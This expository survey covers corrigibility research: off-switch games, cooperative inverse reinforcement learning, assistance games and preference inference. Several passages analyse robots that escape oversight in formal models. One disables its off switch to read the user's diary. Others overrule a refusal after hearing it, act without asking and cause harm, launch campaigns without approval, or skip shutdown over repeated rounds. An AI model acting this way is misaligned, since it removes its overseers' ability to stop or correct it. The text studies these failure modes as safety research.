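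Under this condition, the two kinds of mistake also have different effects. Suppose the traveller rejects 2% of the hotels she would like and never approves one she would dislike. The second assistant expects her rejections to lose 0.81 and save only 0.5, so it stops asking. Now suppose she approves every hotel she would like and nine in ten of those she would dislike. The assistant keeps asking, because she never rejects a hotel she would like. A robot can therefore keep deferring to someone who approves almost everything, even though her oversight provides very little protection.

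### Choosing the prior

How much error the robot tolerates depends on how much harm it considers possible. The third belief in the table combines a 99% chance of the second belief with a 1% chance that the hotel is a disaster worth −1,000.

| Belief about the hotel | Booking at once | Asking, if she never errs | Error rate above which it stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
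| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −10 to 90, with a 1% chance of −1,000 | 29.6 | 40.1 | 21% |

The third assistant is almost as sure as the second that the traveller will like the hotel, but it tolerates 17 times as much error.

Neth argues that this dependence on the prior defeats the purpose of the game. The game was meant to help with the difficulty of writing a reward function that captures what people want, but writing the correct prior over what they want is presumably just as hard. This slightly overstates the problem, because a cautious prior is easier to write than a correct reward function. A designer can add a small chance of disaster without knowing whether the traveller likes expensive hotels. But she has to know which actions could be disastrous and roughly how likely that is, and the robot will be overconfident about any disaster she fails to anticipate. A robot can also be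 confidently wrong because its model of human rewards contains an error, a case that Carey examines in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017).

A robot can also be too uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate a designer who builds a robot for customers she has not met. Each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of what an action is worth to them, and the designer can make the robot treat these estimates as noisier than they are. This strengthens the robot's incentive to wait for approval, but it also makes the robot less useful once its uncertainty exceeds the correct level. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from, because it has to pick one to propose, and it will often pick the wrong one if it discounts most of what the customer has told it.

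A robot's uncertainty should match the evidence, so the game favours robots that track how much they don't know. Benavoli and colleagues tested this with learned preferences. In their running example, a person compares risottos that differ only in the amount of butter, and the robot infers her tastes from her choices. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes did. Using a rough approximation of the correct distribution changed the robots' decisions relatively little.

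The single-estimate robot's failure follows from the theorem, since the robot acts as if it were certain and knows that the human makes mistakes. The other robots' better results depended on a prior identical to the distribution that generated the simulated human's tastes. Benavoli and colleagues concede that such a shared prior is unlikely in real applications. More comparisons would also reduce the robot's uncertainty, and therefore its reason to defer.

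### Listening without obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a well-known theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that free information never makes a decision worse on average, provided the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth questions both the theorem's conditions and the comparison.

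Some agents have reasons to refuse free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because the evidence might mislead it. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities because it lacks the data for exact ones may do the same. Even an agent that maximises expected utility can rationally refuse information if it thinks there is any chance it will update incorrectly. Neth thinks advanced systems should allow for this chance, since exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical machine can malfunction. These arguments show that refusal is possible, but not that it would be common. Neth replies that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic and that nobody has shown such failures to be rare.

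His objection to the comparison itself is stronger. Suppose the second assistant thinks 2% of the traveller's answers are misleading, and she says no. It calculates a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, with an average utility of 45, and an 84% chance that she would dislike it, with an average utility of -5. The expected utility of booking is still positive, at about 2.8, so the assistant would still prefer to book it. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely has an expected utility of 40, the same as ignoring her from the start, while committing to follow her answer has a slightly lower one. Good's theorem gives the robot a reason to listen, but in this case it would overrule her refusal after hearing it.

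Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, described this behaviour to Hadfield-Menell as calculated deference. He worried that it would be brittle if the system were wrong about what he wanted, and said he would prefer a robot that stopped even when it thought stopping was a mistake. Hadfield-Menell replied that calculated deference achieves more utility in the model, because it is the optimal policy and plain obedience may not be. He added that a self-driving car, for example, should not wait for a passenger who needs time to work out what is happening on the road. His reply is correct by the model's standard, but that standard relies on the robot's own probabilities, which Filan worried might be wrong.

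The robot might also find out what the human wants without asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their game, in which the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information. Suppose one in ten of the traveller's answers is wrong, so asking yields 15.4 for the first assistant. If it could disable its off switch, read her diary and learn exactly what the hotel is worth to her, it would expect 18. It would then have a reason to disable the switch, even though it is uncertain and wants only what she wants. For this reason, *The Veto Variable* describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture".

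### When the robot knows more

In the original game, the robot knows nothing that the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give both players private information and find that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In one example, a robot helps someone delete files by running a piece of code. There are three possible versions of her operating system and two types of code, and all six combinations are equally likely. She can see something about the version, and the robot can see the type of code. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it yields 0.

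| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. If the robot always asks, she should refuse on either form of version 1 and approve on version 2. This is the best they can do, and it yields 1 on average. Asking about type A code is worthwhile because her refusal prevents a loss of 2 on version 1.1, though it also gives up a gain of 1 on version 1.0.

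Now suppose she can see the full version number. On version 1.1 she should approve, because the average of −2 and +3 is positive. Asking about type A code no longer prevents the loss of 2, but it still gives up the gain of 1 on version 1.0. Better information for the human therefore makes the robot defer less, since it now does better to run type A code without asking and to ask only about type B. The average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always asked.

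She is better off by the model's measure, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function may not include everything she cares about. If she also values being able to stop the machine, the higher payoff may not be worth the loss of control. They leave open how often such examples arise in real life.

In the general results, always deferring is optimal for the robot if the human observes everything the robot observes, and the robot never needs to defer if it observes everything she observes. Letting the robot report all its observations restores deference, but a partial report may not help. In one construction, adding a single message to the robot's vocabulary changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

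Hidden information can also make a robot stay silent about a danger. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf will collapse, with an average loss of 840. The supervisor can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard and a 70% chance of a gain of 430. She therefore expects an average gain of 49 and would approve the grasp if the robot asked. Asking reduces the payoff by 100. Because the robot expects her to approve anyway, it pulls the item without asking, and the shelf collapses.

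If she understood a question from the robot as a warning, she would stop the grasp, and asking would be worthwhile. The failure therefore comes from how the two communicate, not from their goals. The rules of Tong's game also contribute, because they let the robot only go ahead or ask, whereas the robot in the original game could also switch itself off.

### More rounds and more robots

In the original game, shutdown prevents only the action the robot has just proposed. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) considers a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. It correctly concludes that this action is bad, but 99 rounds remain and the other action may be good, so instead of shutting down it skips the round and proposes the other action in the next one. Freedman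 and Gleave repair this by letting the human also answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she still chooses shutdown, the robot can infer that nothing else it might propose is worth staying on for. The repair works only if she judges this correctly, which becomes harder as the robot's plans grow longer.

Freedman and Gleave also consider the time that asking takes. If a question takes 1 unit of the traveller's time, the second hotel assistant no longer asks even a traveller who never errs, because its incentive to ask was only 0.5. This may be what she wants, since few people would keep an assistant that asked permission before picking up each mug. Freedman and Gleave point out that a robot that skips such questions may still switch off when someone tells it to, whereas in the original game, acting without asking and disabling the switch are the same move. They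 suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. In their examples, the robots that fail the strict definition usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out a plan that the human has just rejected.

A robot that would defer to a human when acting alone may not defer when other robots are involved. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two advertising agents with the same human manager, each in charge of one campaign. Each agent is mildly optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. If the other campaign were cancelled, each would let the manager decide. When both campaigns are possible, an agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign, which it expects to do harm, so both agents launch without asking. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate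 values, but even adding a constant to that sum can break the guarantee.

### A robot that already wants to help

All of these models assume that the robot already aims to maximise the human's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to such a robot, and that building one is a difficult open problem. Making a robot uncertain about what people want does not give it this aim. A robot that cares only about clean floors may not know whether its owner likes them clean. When she reaches for the switch, it learns something about her preferences, but that gives it no reason to stop.

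The game also starts after the robot has formed its belief about the action. The game comes from a broader framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot with the right aim forms such beliefs by watching and working with a person.

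## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot act in the same world over many steps, and only the person knows what she wants. Later papers usually call it an assistance game, a name that also covers related games such as the off-switch game.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is meant to fix two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that the robot adopts the reward function it learns, so a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning will try to get coffee for itself. The cooperative version instead gives the robot a fixed aim, maximising her reward, and lets it learn what that reward is. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that the ordinary method assumes the owner acts as if the robot did not need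 to learn anything. An owner who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

The game is a Markov decision process (MDP) with two players, a person and a robot. Its reward function depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants. θ and the starting state are drawn from a prior that both players know. Only the person sees θ, but both players know how the reward depends on it. They both see the state and each other's actions, and they receive the same reward at every step.

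These rules give the players reasons to teach and learn without explicitly requiring either. The robot can get more reward if it knows θ, so it has a reason to learn it. The human receives the same reward as the robot, so she has a reason to accept a slightly worse result now if the robot can learn something useful for later from her action.

### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper illustrates this with a small game, which Stuart Russell also uses in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A paperclip is worth t to the person and a staple is worth 1 − t, where t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends.

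The robot can learn nothing more, so it acts on m, its average estimate of t. Ninety clips are then worth 90m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are worth 50. The robot makes clips if m is above 5/9 (about 0.556), staples if m is below 4/9 (about 0.444), and 50 of each in between.

If she ignored the robot, she would make two clips whenever t was above 0.5 and one of each only when t was exactly 0.5. A robot that expected this would infer an average t of 0.75 from two clips and make 90 clips. From one of each, it would infer that t = 0.5 and make 50 of each. Once she knows how the robot would respond, she can compare the totals.

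| She makes | The robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two clips | 90 clips | 2t + 90t = 92t |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − t) |

Making one of each beats making two clips when 92t is below 51, so when t is below 51/92 (about 0.554). It beats making two staples when t is above 41/92 (about 0.446). She should therefore make one of each when t is between these two values. The robot's answers are still best after she changes her behaviour, so neither player can gain by changing alone.

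Suppose t is 0.52 and she makes two clips anyway, because they are worth 1.04 to her and one of each is worth only 1. The robot then makes 90 clips, worth 46.8, and the total is 47.8 instead of 51. She gains 0.04 on her own work but loses 3.2 on the robot's.

Averaged over all values of t, teaching raises the total only from 69 to 69.27. Even if the robot knew t exactly, the total would be only 69.28, so her three crude signals convey almost everything this robot can use.

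### From two players to one

Planning for two players with different information is usually much harder than planning for one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty by imagining a coordinator that cannot see θ and instructs both players in advance. It gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make two clips if t is above 0.554". The coordinator then observes her action and updates its belief about θ. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with one decision-maker, whose hidden state combines the state of the world with θ. The robot can therefore play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ.

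The coordinator still has many rules to consider. If θ had ten possible values and the human had three actions, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the need to search through them. The planner works backwards from the last step, so at each step it has already computed how the robot would respond to anything the human might do. It can therefore calculate her best action for each θ directly and has to search only over the robot's actions.

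The same change allows for a person who makes mistakes. The planner can replace her best action with probabilities over her possible actions, as long as these depend on how much each action is worth to her given the robot's plans. The noisy human in the off-switch game is an example. But the planner must be given the probabilities, so the model only allows kinds of irrationality that the designer has already specified.

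### Where the specification went

The robot doesn't need to be told the reward parameter t, but the designer must give it a list of possible rewards, a prior over that list and a way to interpret the human's behaviour. Mistakes in these three inputs have very different consequences.

A wrong prior is often harmless. If she plays as the robot expects and makes one of each, the robot can infer that t is between 0.446 and 0.554. Making 50 of each is best for every t in that range, so the prior doesn't affect its choice. The prior matters more when she might make mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks t is either 0.1 or 0.9, assigns 99% probability to 0.1, and expects her to give the wrong signal 5% of the time. If t is really 0.9 and she makes two clips, the robot's probability for 0.9 rises only to 16%, so it makes staples. If she can make two more clips before it acts, the probability rises to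 78%, and it makes clips.

No amount of evidence helps the robot if her real wishes are missing from the list. Under every value of t, 50 of each is worth 50, so a robot that could also choose to make nothing would never do so, even if she had no room for another hundred items. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that many failures, in theory and in practice, come from missing features like this. His example was Facebook, which can measure how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it.

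The robot can also misread the human's behaviour, because the game allows more than one way to interpret it. Suppose the robot takes two staples to mean "make clips" and two clips to mean "make staples". If the human knows this, she will use the reversed code too, and again neither player can gain by changing alone. At t = 0.9 they get 81.2, almost as much as the 82.8 they get with the normal code. But if she uses the normal code and the robot uses the reversed one, the robot responds to her two clips by making 90 staples, and the total is 10.8.

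Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction assumes someone can program both players to follow an agreed policy, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell contrasted two ways for a person in a maze to show a robot what she wants. She can solve the maze as well as she can, which conveys limited information but works as long as people roughly do what they want. Or she can use her moves as a code for her whole reward function, which could convey almost anything but could cause unlimited harm if the robot decodes it wrongly. He said the code turns preference specification into "a preference specification specification problem".

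Later versions let the robot be unsure about more things, but they still need a list of the possibilities. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, the robot knows neither the person's tastes nor how rational she is, but the set of types she might belong to is common knowledge.

### Literal and pragmatic robots

A robot can read a person literally, as someone only doing the task, or pragmatically, as someone who chooses her actions partly to inform it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, compare these readings in a block-building game. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot each add one more. They can make a wide shape by placing both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape by placing one at the side and one on top, in either order.

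Suppose the robot starts out 20% sure that she wants the wide shape, and she puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. Its probability for the wide shape rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she starts with the top instead, it adds a block at the side and again completes the tall shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, she cannot get that shape, and assuming she is more rational does not help.

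A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape, and knew she was dealing with a slightly unreliable literal robot, would put her block on top because that signal is clearer. It concludes that a block at the side must mean the wide shape. This inference works only if the imagined literal robot is slightly unreliable. A perfectly reliable one would build the tall shape after either signal, so she would have no reason to prefer one signal to the other.

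Whether pragmatic reading helps depends on the person. If 20% of people want the wide shape, the pairs build the wrong shape this often:

| | She chooses her block to inform the robot | She just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 0% | 40% |
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |

The pragmatic robot does badly with someone who just builds, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that a similar ranking holds in every game with a shared payoff, where a robot that reads a teacher literally never does worse than one that reads a non-teacher as a teacher. The proof assumes that each robot responds optimally to the person it expects, and that teaching improves results with a literal robot.

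Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who walked through grids of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or took away points. Half of them knew that someone else would learn from their route. The literal robot inferred the rewards more accurately even from the people who were trying to teach, though for them the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, which reduces the pragmatic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's. They also found that a model of humans that predicts behaviour better can lead to worse inferences about rewards. They warn against exchanging the problem of specifying objectives for an equally hard problem of "human specification".

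Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, no matter how accurate its model of them is. The table partly supports this, because someone who learns the pragmatic robot's code can always get the shape she wants, whereas a fifth of people can never get theirs from the literal robot. A user who will work with the same robot for years may find the code worth learning, but a passer-by won't.

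They also prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution in a class of games. Each possible goal must have signals that no other goal shares, and sending them must not reduce the reward. The robot must have a complete list of possible goals, and the result holds in the limit of perfect rationality. The paperclip game fails both conditions on signals, since it has three signals for infinitely many values of t, and the right signal at t = 0.52 lowers her reward by 0.04.

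### Preferences that change

The original game assumes that the person knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell gave the example of an alien who has never tasted tea or coffee, so her first choice is little evidence of which she prefers. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the person learns what she likes by trying things. A simulated assistant that accounted for her learning improved her results, but one that assumed she already knew her preferences could leave her worse off than having no assistant.

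*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets a person's preferences change in every round of a repeated game. The person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both then see the reward. The benchmark is the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. The paper gives efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, guarantee on average at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that total. It also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction.

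This assistant needs no prior or list of rewards, which seems to remove much of the specification problem. But it receives the true reward after every round, so someone must be able to measure how well each action served the person it assists. That is reasonable if she can say at once whether she liked the coffee, but much less so for advice whose effects take years to appear. The guarantee also requires that she follow a prescribed learning algorithm and that the assistant's actions not influence her later preferences.

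### Several people

When a robot assists several people, the players no longer share one reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that maximises some combination of everyone's rewards while each person maximises her own. The designer has to choose the combination. Two standard choices are the sum of the rewards and the reward of the worst-off person, and no amount of observing people's behaviour can show the designer which to use.

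People now have a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose Ann's t is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.3, and the robot asks both and maximises the sum of their rewards. If both are honest, it makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to each person. If Bob claims that his t is 0, it makes 90 staples, worth 63 to Bob and 36 to Ann. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s. Roughly, a procedure in which nobody can ever gain by lying must limit the outcome to two options, let one person decide, or pick at random among such procedures.

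Gibbard's result assumes that people care only about what the robot finally does. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) have people demonstrate their preferences through work that matters to them, so that misleading the robot means accepting worse results from that work. If they care enough about those direct results, honesty is always their best strategy. Even if they care less than that, they can have far less reason to mislead the robot. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter a reason to be dishonest falls from 1/3 to 1/9 when each voter cares as much about the direct result of her own vote as about the final outcome.

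This remedy works best when the robot contributes little, because a more productive robot weakens the person's incentive to be honest. In the paperclip game, the person makes 2 items and the robot makes 90 or 100, so she loses almost nothing by exaggerating compared with what she could gain.

### An assistant in Minecraft

For years researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of *Minecraft*, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

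An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from building.

Their own algorithm uses a neural network to estimate, from what has happened so far, which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to plan the assistant's moves. In simulation, this assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%.

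The choice of human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, using recordings of five people. The two that assumed nearly optimal behaviour predicted real actions very badly, built much faster than real people and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

They then tested the assistant with 16 people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than when they worked alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

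The house-building experiment is good evidence that a machine can handle uncertainty over an enormous list of goals, but the experimenters wrote the list. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as its training houses, and the experimenters told each participant which one to build. Because the reward counts only blocks, it could not reflect a participant's preference for building the roof herself.

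### Language models and the purpose of the framework

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for language models. One model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and little to gain from fooling the user. The prior would be a collection of task descriptions, and the human model would be a language model's imitation of a person.

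Developers already train assistants with simulated users in a similar way. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a small language model met more of the requirements on a checklist after such training, whichever simulator it practised with. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes growing evidence that chat models are poor stand-ins for people because they are too predictable, cooperative and well organised. Most of this training still uses chat models as the simulated users. An assistant that has practised only with users who explain themselves clearly may misread those who don't, much as the pragmatic robot misreads someone who just builds.

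Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP in 2021 that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that building current systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk. Truly advanced systems would need to track kinds of uncertainty about people's goals that the inference methods of the time could not handle. He thought the games were more useful for finding the limits of what people can communicate. If even the best pair of policies leaves the robot ignorant of something that matters, the designer knows that the robot needs more interaction before release. In the paperclip game, for example, if the person makes two clips, the robot can infer only that t is above 0.554. That is enough for choosing among its three batches, but far too imprecise for working out how many staples she would trade for a clip.

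## Inferring preferences from imperfect human behaviour

In assistance games, a robot learns what a person wants, but its designers have to supply the model of human behaviour. A more ambitious approach would infer from her behaviour both what she wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never be enough to infer both.

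Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if applying the planner to the reward function produces exactly her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already has her complete policy, so it can predict everything she will ever do or say and lacks only the split into planner and reward function.

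### A slice of cake

Suppose a woman eats a slice of cake every evening and then says she regrets it. Most people would guess that she enjoys the cake but cares more about her health. For example, the pleasure might be worth 2 to her and the later harm −5. If she counts only 30% of the later harm while the cake is in front of her, eating it seems to be worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she eats it. The table compares this intended reading with three others that predict the same behaviour.

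| Reading | Her reward | Her planner | What a robot maximising that reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2 for the pleasure, −5 for the harm | Counts 30% of later harm | Keeps cake out of the house |
| Fully rational | 1 for eating, 1 for saying she regrets it | Picks the best action | Serves cake |
| Anti-rational | −1 for eating, −1 for saying she regrets it | Picks the worst action | Throws the cake away |
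| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Eats and then voices regret, whatever the reward | Anything at all |

A robot that reads her as anti-rational happens to give good advice about cake. But that reading applies to everything else she does, so the robot would also stop her from phoning her sister or taking her medicine.

The same construction works for any behaviour. The rational reading gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to every alternative, and the anti-rational reading reverses both the reward and the planner. Any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because some planner turns it into her policy. Watching her in new situations doesn't help, since each reading can explain what she does there too. If the robot assumes nothing about her planner, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the maximum possible. For example, with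 two options and no information about which she prefers, it can do no better than toss a coin.

### Simple explanations

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the simplest pair compatible with a person's behaviour takes a million bits. Adding a short instruction, "apply this planner to this reward", turns that program into a description of her policy. Another short instruction, "give 1 for whatever this policy does", turns the policy into the rational reading. If each instruction takes 100 bits, the rational reading needs at most 1,000,200 bits. It is therefore always among the simplest, as are the anti-rational and indifferent readings. Armstrong said in a talk that the simplest explanations of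 human behaviour tend to treat every decision we make as the best one available.

The proof of this step assumes that the programming language can express such instructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than these readings. They point out that it must record the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, so the pair must specify how much of each price was a mistake. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and people, and even with the order of the questions. The rational reading needs none of this information, because it treats nothing people do as a mistake.

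The conjecture is open to doubt. The intended pair may be complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest description of that behaviour may be the wants and faulty planning that produced it. A similar argument would seem to show that we cannot use simplicity to find the laws of physics, since the law "these exact events happen" fits any history.

Every compatible pair predicts the woman's behaviour correctly, which can be enough for a physicist but not for the robot. The robot will maximise the preferences in the pair and try to overcome the planning half, so it needs the right split. Reversing both halves of the intended pair gives a woman who dislikes pleasure, wants to be ill and plans backwards. This pair takes only a few more bits to specify than the intended one, and in some programming languages it may take fewer. So even if the conjecture is false, the robot's choice between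 her real wishes and their exact opposite depends on a few bits, and no observation of her behaviour can correct a wrong choice.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the indifferent reading is still among the simplest, because it takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex rules out the readings in the table but still allows mixtures, such as one in which a woman is rational at home and indifferent at work.

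### Adding normative assumptions

The result rules out inferring preferences without normative assumptions, which are assumptions about wants or rationality that no amount of observed behaviour can supply. It still allows inference with them, and two are enough for the cake example. The first is that the woman's regret is usually sincere. This rules out the rational reading, in which she merely likes to express regret; the indifferent reading, in which she has nothing to regret; and the reversed pair, in which the cake did her good. It is consistent with the anti-rational reading, which also implies that she would be better off without cake. The second assumption, that most of what she does in a day serves her interests, rules out that reading.

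Neither assumption is always true. She may claim to regret the cake because her host is on a diet, and a robot that allows for this needs another assumption about when to believe her. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must already share many such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's mistakes. Their result makes precise Christiano's earlier informal argument that a model of mistakes has to come from something other than predictive accuracy.

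Evidence about a person's preferences might come partly from looking inside their head. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may be calling because her cards suggest that she will win and she wants the money, or because Bob's confidence suggests that she will lose and she wants to flatter him. If Alice were a computer program, we could read which calculation she had made. But brains don't come with labelled variables, and even in a program we would have to know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" really stood for that.

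### Harmless and harmful errors

Every practical method of inference makes normative assumptions, usually by choosing one planner and treating it as close enough to how people really act. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how close it has to be for three common planners. The optimality model, which assumes that people always act in the best way, tolerates no error. The noisily rational model, which also appears in the off-switch game, assumes that people choose better actions more often, and it tolerates a good deal of error. The maximum causal entropy model, which assumes that people seek reward while keeping their actions as random as they can, falls between the other two.

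Misjudging how noisy someone is does no harm to a robot that uses the noisily rational model. If she chooses fruit over cake 73% of the time, the robot may conclude that fruit is better by 1 or by 5, depending on the noise it assumes, but it ranks her options correctly either way. (In the off-switch game the same mistake can matter, because the noise level helps determine whether the robot waits for her decision.)

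A robot can be wrong about the whole pattern of a person's mistakes and still learn which policy is best for her, as long as she sometimes tries every action and chooses the best one most often in every situation. If she would be better off skipping cake and skips it on six evenings in ten, the robot can learn this whatever her reasons for eating it on the other four. But if she eats it on six evenings in ten, the robot concludes that she is better off with cake. Temptation and procrastination are the hard cases because they can make the worse action the usual one.

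None of the three models is robust to an error about how a person discounts the future or how her actions affect the world. A later paper by Skalse and Abate shows that even a small error of this kind can lead to a very different reward function, contrary to what they presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies in the same order. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance can reach about 0.5, which they consider very large.

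For example, suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.89 for a woman whose true factor is 0.9, and nothing she cares about is worth more than 1. The reward function it learns might wrongly include a loan that pays 890 now and costs 1,000 at the next step. At 0.89 the loan is worth 890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, so the robot expects the same behaviour with or without it, and no observation will remove it. At 0.9 the loan is worth −10, which outweighs everything she really cares about. A better estimate of her discount factor doesn't solve the problem, because a larger loan would produce the same loss.

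Nothing would lead a learning method biased towards small rewards to infer the loan. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the designer would then have to be sure that the restricted set still included the true reward function.

They also prove that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can produce an error close to 1. In simple cases, an error this large can do little harm. At a noise level of 1, someone who prefers cake to fruit by 0.01 chooses cake 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time, so a robot could easily confuse the two. This counts as the worst possible error because the scale doesn't measure how strongly people care, but neither person would lose much by it.

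### Experiments with wrong human models

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its worst case depends on a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot expects, except in the actions that happen to be in the robot's data. Its positive result rests on an assumption that excludes such people. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely again. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the robot's model of it. The constant c is larger when the data fit wrong rewards much worse than the right one. The assumption seems natural, but it fails in a simple navigation task that the paper describes.

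The experiments tested whether the good case is typical. In one set, simulated people crossed grids containing lava, where 30% of moves went astray, and the robot had to infer how much they valued the goal. Some underestimated the risk, and others were short-sighted. In another set, the robot watched players of the game *Lunar Lander* and had to infer where the landing pad was. The ten real people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players and gave the robot a series of human models, from a nearly perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The robot inferred the reward more accurately as the model got closer to the imitation.

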